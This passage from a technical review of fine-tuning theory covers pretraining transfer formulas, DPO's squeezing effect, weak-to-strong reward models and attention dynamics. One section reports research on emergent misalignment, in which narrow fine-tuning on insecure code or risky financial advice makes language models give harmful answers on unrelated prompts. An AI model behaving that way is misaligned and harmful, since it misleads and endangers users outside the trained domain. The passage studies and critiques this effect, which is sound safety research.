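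Their linear version gives explicit formulas for the case in which fine-tuning trains only the readout. With unlimited pretraining data, a richness of $\gamma$ amplifies the features along the pretraining task's direction, with strength $\chi=\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}-1$. Let $\alpha$ be the alignment between the two tasks, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and let $\nu$ be the number of fine-tuning examples per input, at most 1. The error, as a share of the target's variance, is then

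$$(1-\nu)\left[1-\alpha^2(2a-a^2)\right],\qquad a=\frac{\chi\nu}{1+\chi\nu}.$$

Without pretraining, the error is $1-\nu$. With one example for every four inputs ($\nu=0.25$) and $\chi=3$, the error after pretraining is 0.75 if the tasks are unrelated, 0.62 if $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.24 if they are identical. Pretraining never increases the error in this formula, so the next step is to drop the assumption of unlimited pretraining data.

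As pretraining becomes extremely rich, the features collapse onto a single direction, and with limited data that direction is partly noise. If pretraining had $\nu_1$ examples per input, again at most 1, and its noise is unrelated to the new task, the error is

$$1-\nu_1\alpha^2,$$

regardless of the amount of fine-tuning data. With $\nu_1=0.5$ and identical tasks, it is stuck at 0.5. Training from scratch does better once it has more than one example for every two inputs. The direction to test is therefore that rich pretraining helps most when fine-tuning data are scarce.

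Lauditi and colleagues tested this with two-layer ReLU networks on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. Richer pretraining lowered the error when there were few images of the new classes, and the advantage shrank as the number of images grew. In another run, they pretrained a network of 20,000 neurons on 10,000 images and fine-tuned all its weights on 200 images of two other classes. Pretraining lowered the error at every level of fine-tuning richness, and the infinite-width equations predicted the curves well.

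For moderately rich pretraining on limited data, three coefficients of the linear theory were left unsolved and their form was guessed from the collapsed case, so the theory's agreement with the first image experiment is qualitative. Pretraining caused harm in artificial tasks but not in the image tests. For example, pretraining on a fifth-degree Hermite polynomial gave no benefit on a second-degree one, although the two hidden directions had an overlap of 0.8. These networks are very wide but have only one hidden layer, so the results don't show what happens in a deep network.

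### Predicting one training step

Theorists can also analyse large models directly if they give up on predicting the whole of training. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, ask how a single update on one example changes the model's predictions on another. For a model that produces one token, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives their formula as

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\,|\,x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x).$$

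$G$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores that the model gives each possible token on the training example $x$. The tangent kernel $K$ determines how a training step on $x$ changes the scores on the other example $x'$, and $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it holds for small steps in a network of any size. But researchers have to measure $K$ in the model itself, and if $K$ changes during training, the formula can't predict much beyond the next step.

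It can explain why DPO can eventually make even the preferred answers less likely, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. Lowering the log-probability of one answer lowers its score and raises each other answer's score in proportion to that other answer's current probability. Suppose a model gives four answers 70, 20, 9 and 1 per cent of the time, and training lowers the log-probability of the last one. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 80, 14, 5.6 and 0.2 per cent. The two middle answers lose probability to the one that was already most likely.

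*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, traces the effect to rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such a comparison is small, but DPO often still pushes too hard against the rejected answer.

A one-token model can't fully reproduce the squeezing effect. If each token has its own freely adjustable score, the normalising terms of the preferred and rejected tokens cancel, and the preferred token always becomes more likely. Longer answers diverge after their first few tokens, and each later token then has its own set of alternatives. The terms no longer cancel, and making the rejected answer less likely can affect the preferred one through shared weights. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the formula only to the first token of a response because sequences are more complicated.

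The source of the training answers matters too. In the example above, a policy that generates its own training data would produce the fourth answer only 1 per cent of the time, so the average push against it would be 100 times weaker than if every example contained it. Ren and Sutherland say their framework helps explain the advantages of training with DPO on answers from the current policy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the policy generates new training responses at every iteration. Both $x$ and $G$ then depend on earlier updates. Most small-network analyses avoid this dependence by fixing the data distribution in advance.

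### Reward models on unfamiliar comparisons

According to Higuchi and colleagues' analysis, a reward model's accuracy on reference responses guarantees little about its accuracy on the responses a new policy produces. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a related claim on reward models with 8 billion weights. They used weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from preference data and then labels comparisons to train a larger one. Researchers use this method to imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves.

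The teachers had 1 or 1.7 billion weights. Le and colleagues used two model families, three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each student on one dataset, then tested it on new comparisons from that dataset and on the other two datasets of the same kind. Across both model families, this gave 24 transfers from one dataset to another. They also compared the students with models of the same size trained on the datasets' original labels.

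Students trained in the simplest way fell short of this ceiling by an average of 1.01 points on the dataset they trained on and 6.37 points on the others. The teacher's labels account for 1.15 of those 6.37 points. The other 5.22 would remain even if the students had trained on the original labels, so most of the shortfall on other datasets comes from moving between datasets rather than from weak supervision.

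The title slightly overstates the results. The students still beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 transfers, and a student's gain on its training dataset could overstate or understate its gains on other datasets. One student, trained on UltraFeedback, beat its teacher by 1.7 points on that dataset, by 5.8 on a second and by 0.6 on a third. Another gained only 0.5 points on its own dataset but more than 5 on each of the others.

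This supports the direction of the claim but doesn't test its mechanism. In the theory, the new policy itself shifts toward responses whose reward is overestimated. Le and colleagues instead changed the dataset, and relied mainly on accuracy at ranking fixed pairs of responses. Their datasets also differ in prompts, writing style and labelling rules, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

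They did test one possible mechanism, feature distortion, by penalising changes in the hidden representations of response tokens during training. The table compares this penalty with other ways of limiting change for a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3. Each number is the student's gain over its teacher, in percentage points.

| Method | HelpSteer3 (training dataset) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
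|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on changes in weights (L2-SP) | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Penalty on changes in representations | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Every restriction improved transfer, as the theory of feature distortion would suggest. Early stopping also helped, although it doesn't in the linear example based on Kumar and colleagues. Distortion may explain part of the gap on other datasets, but penalising changes in representations reduced the average gap across all the experiments only from 6.37 to 5.45 points. In one case, the student did 2.6 points worse than its teacher, and changing the penalty strength or the choice of layer didn't fix this.

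### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code could lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. A good theory of fine-tuning should predict when narrow training data have such broad effects.

A linear calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose the harmfulness of an answer is $g\,c_1$ on ordinary prompts and $g\,c_1+c_2$ on financial ones, where $c_1$ is the weight on a general feature of size $g$ and $c_2$ is the weight on a feature specific to finance. Fine-tuning on harmful financial advice alone requires $g\,c_1+c_2=1$. Gradient flow from zero then makes the answers to ordinary prompts harmful to the degree

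$$\frac{g^2}{g^2+1},$$

which is 0.5 for $g=1$ and 0.9 for $g=3$. If the training data also include harmless answers to ordinary prompts, the only solution is $c_1=0$ and $c_2=1$, and the harm stays within finance. The calculation assumes that a shared feature exists, which is much of what a real theory would have to explain. But it does predict that the harm spreads further as the model fits the narrow data better, and that it spreads most to prompts whose representations overlap with those of the training prompts.

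Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured both relationships in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They used low-rank adaptation to fine-tune two 32-billion-weight Qwen models, and in some experiments Microsoft's Phi-4, on data such as insecure code, bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Other language models scored the fine-tuned models' answers for harmlessness from 0 to 100.

In most cases, a lower loss on the narrow data came with more harmful answers elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues then varied the learning-rate schedule to look for runs that fitted the financial data equally well but caused less broad harm. The largest difference in harm between equally well-fitted runs was 17 points on 24 test questions, but only 2 points on 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark. The apparent exceptions were therefore probably sampling noise. However, every run used the same model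 and training data, so other ways of training might still find a narrower solution.

To study overlap, the researchers measured how close the model's activations on each test prompt were to the 128 main directions of its activations on training prompts before fine-tuning. In the middle of the network, this overlap accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in how closely the later changes on test prompts resembled those on training prompts, compared with 3 per cent for random directions. In the last layer, the overlap accounted for only 26 per cent.

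These results fit the tangent-kernel picture, in which training on one prompt affects another in proportion to their similarity. But they concern changes in the representations of prompts, not harm itself. In a separate test, activations from before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions in scores after fine-tuning. The overlap analysis covered only three combinations of model, training data and test questions, all using Qwen.

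In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show how easily researchers can miss a rival explanation. They alternated between fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and on safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to remove most of the misalignment, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. These results looked like evidence about how a model stores alignment.

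But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Length therefore confounds their first experiment, much as tone does in the reward-model example.

Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden change of direction in the low-rank weights, which Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025 as a sign that misalignment was beginning. One spike appeared around step 200, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour, and later phases of training showed no consistent pattern. They reproduced the basic effect of emergent misalignment but conclude that the evidence for it is less robust than earlier papers claimed. Most of their results come from one model and one dataset.

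### What the small networks leave out

Attention lets a transformer decide how much each token should draw on every other token, depending on what the tokens are. A two-layer network always combines its inputs with the same weights. If we reduce attention to single numbers and remove its normalisation, the output is proportional to a product of three weights (the query, key and value weights). With equal weights, the product $u$ obeys

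$$\frac{du}{dt}=3u^{4/3}(s-u).$$

Starting from 0.01 with $s=1$, a product of three weights gets halfway at time 3.8, compared with 2.3 for a product of two. The slow start is still there, but it lasts longer. Even in the one-layer transformer that Huang and colleagues studied, symmetry reduced attention to essentially one number. A language model has many attention units in each layer, and they can learn different things.

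Adaptive optimisers are a problem especially for theories of long training runs. Malladi and colleagues can treat Adam as sign descent only near the start, because later updates depend on the whole history of gradients. They cite Littwin and Yang (2023), who found that no fixed kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large. In Malladi and colleagues' prompted tasks, Adam and ordinary gradient descent gave accuracies within 4 points of each other. That is reassuring for short fine-tuning runs, but reward models trained on comparisons can keep changing for much longer as their margins grow.

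The table lists the main conclusions from small-network theory with the largest test found for each.

| Conclusion | Assumption it rests on | Largest test found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning is approximately lazy | The pretrained model is nearly right already | RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks, by Malladi and colleagues | Eight tasks passed lenient criteria; five consistently failed |
| Rich pretraining helps most when fine-tuning data are scarce | Very wide network; independent inputs in the explicit formulas | Two-layer networks on CIFAR-10, by Lauditi and colleagues | Direction held; no deep network tested |
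| Full fine-tuning distorts good features | New inputs vary in directions the training data miss | Image classifiers, by Kumar and colleagues; 8-billion-weight reward models, by Le and colleagues | Preserving features usually helped, but closed only a small part of the reward models' gap |
| Starting weights determine which features fine-tuning reuses | Paired pathways in a diagonal network | ResNet and transformer experiments, by Anguita and colleagues | Smaller early layers helped, but the theory's mechanism can't apply to a ResNet |
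| Two-timescale training adds a missing feature without damaging the others | Known features start exact; the spare neuron starts very small | A pretrained 100-neuron network, by Boursier and Flammarion | Held, with more training and data |
| Low-rank fine-tuning finds a large new direction without a long plateau | The direction is perpendicular to the pretrained features | Simulations with up to 2,000 inputs, by Dayi and Chen | Held, including with a non-perpendicular direction |
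| Exponential weighting sharply reduces the scores needed to find a feature | Gaussian inputs, one hidden direction, noise independent of the answer | None | Untested |
| Accuracy on familiar answers doesn't guarantee accuracy on others | The new answers were rare in the training data | 24 transfers with 8-billion-weight reward models, by Le and colleagues | Direction held; mechanism untested |
| Separate reward models handle rewording better than DPO's implicit ones | Frozen representations | Models of up to 8 billion weights, by Razin and colleagues | Held for rewording; reversed for mathematics and code after training on chat |
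| Low reward variance slows policy training | Gradient flow on the RLHF objective | Reward models of up to 8 billion weights, by Razin and colleagues | Broadly held, but high variance didn't guarantee the highest true reward |
| Small gaps in problem length help training from final answers | Wrong steps rarely give the right answer | A 4-billion-weight model, by Huang and colleagues | Direction held, though the hardest problems also differed |
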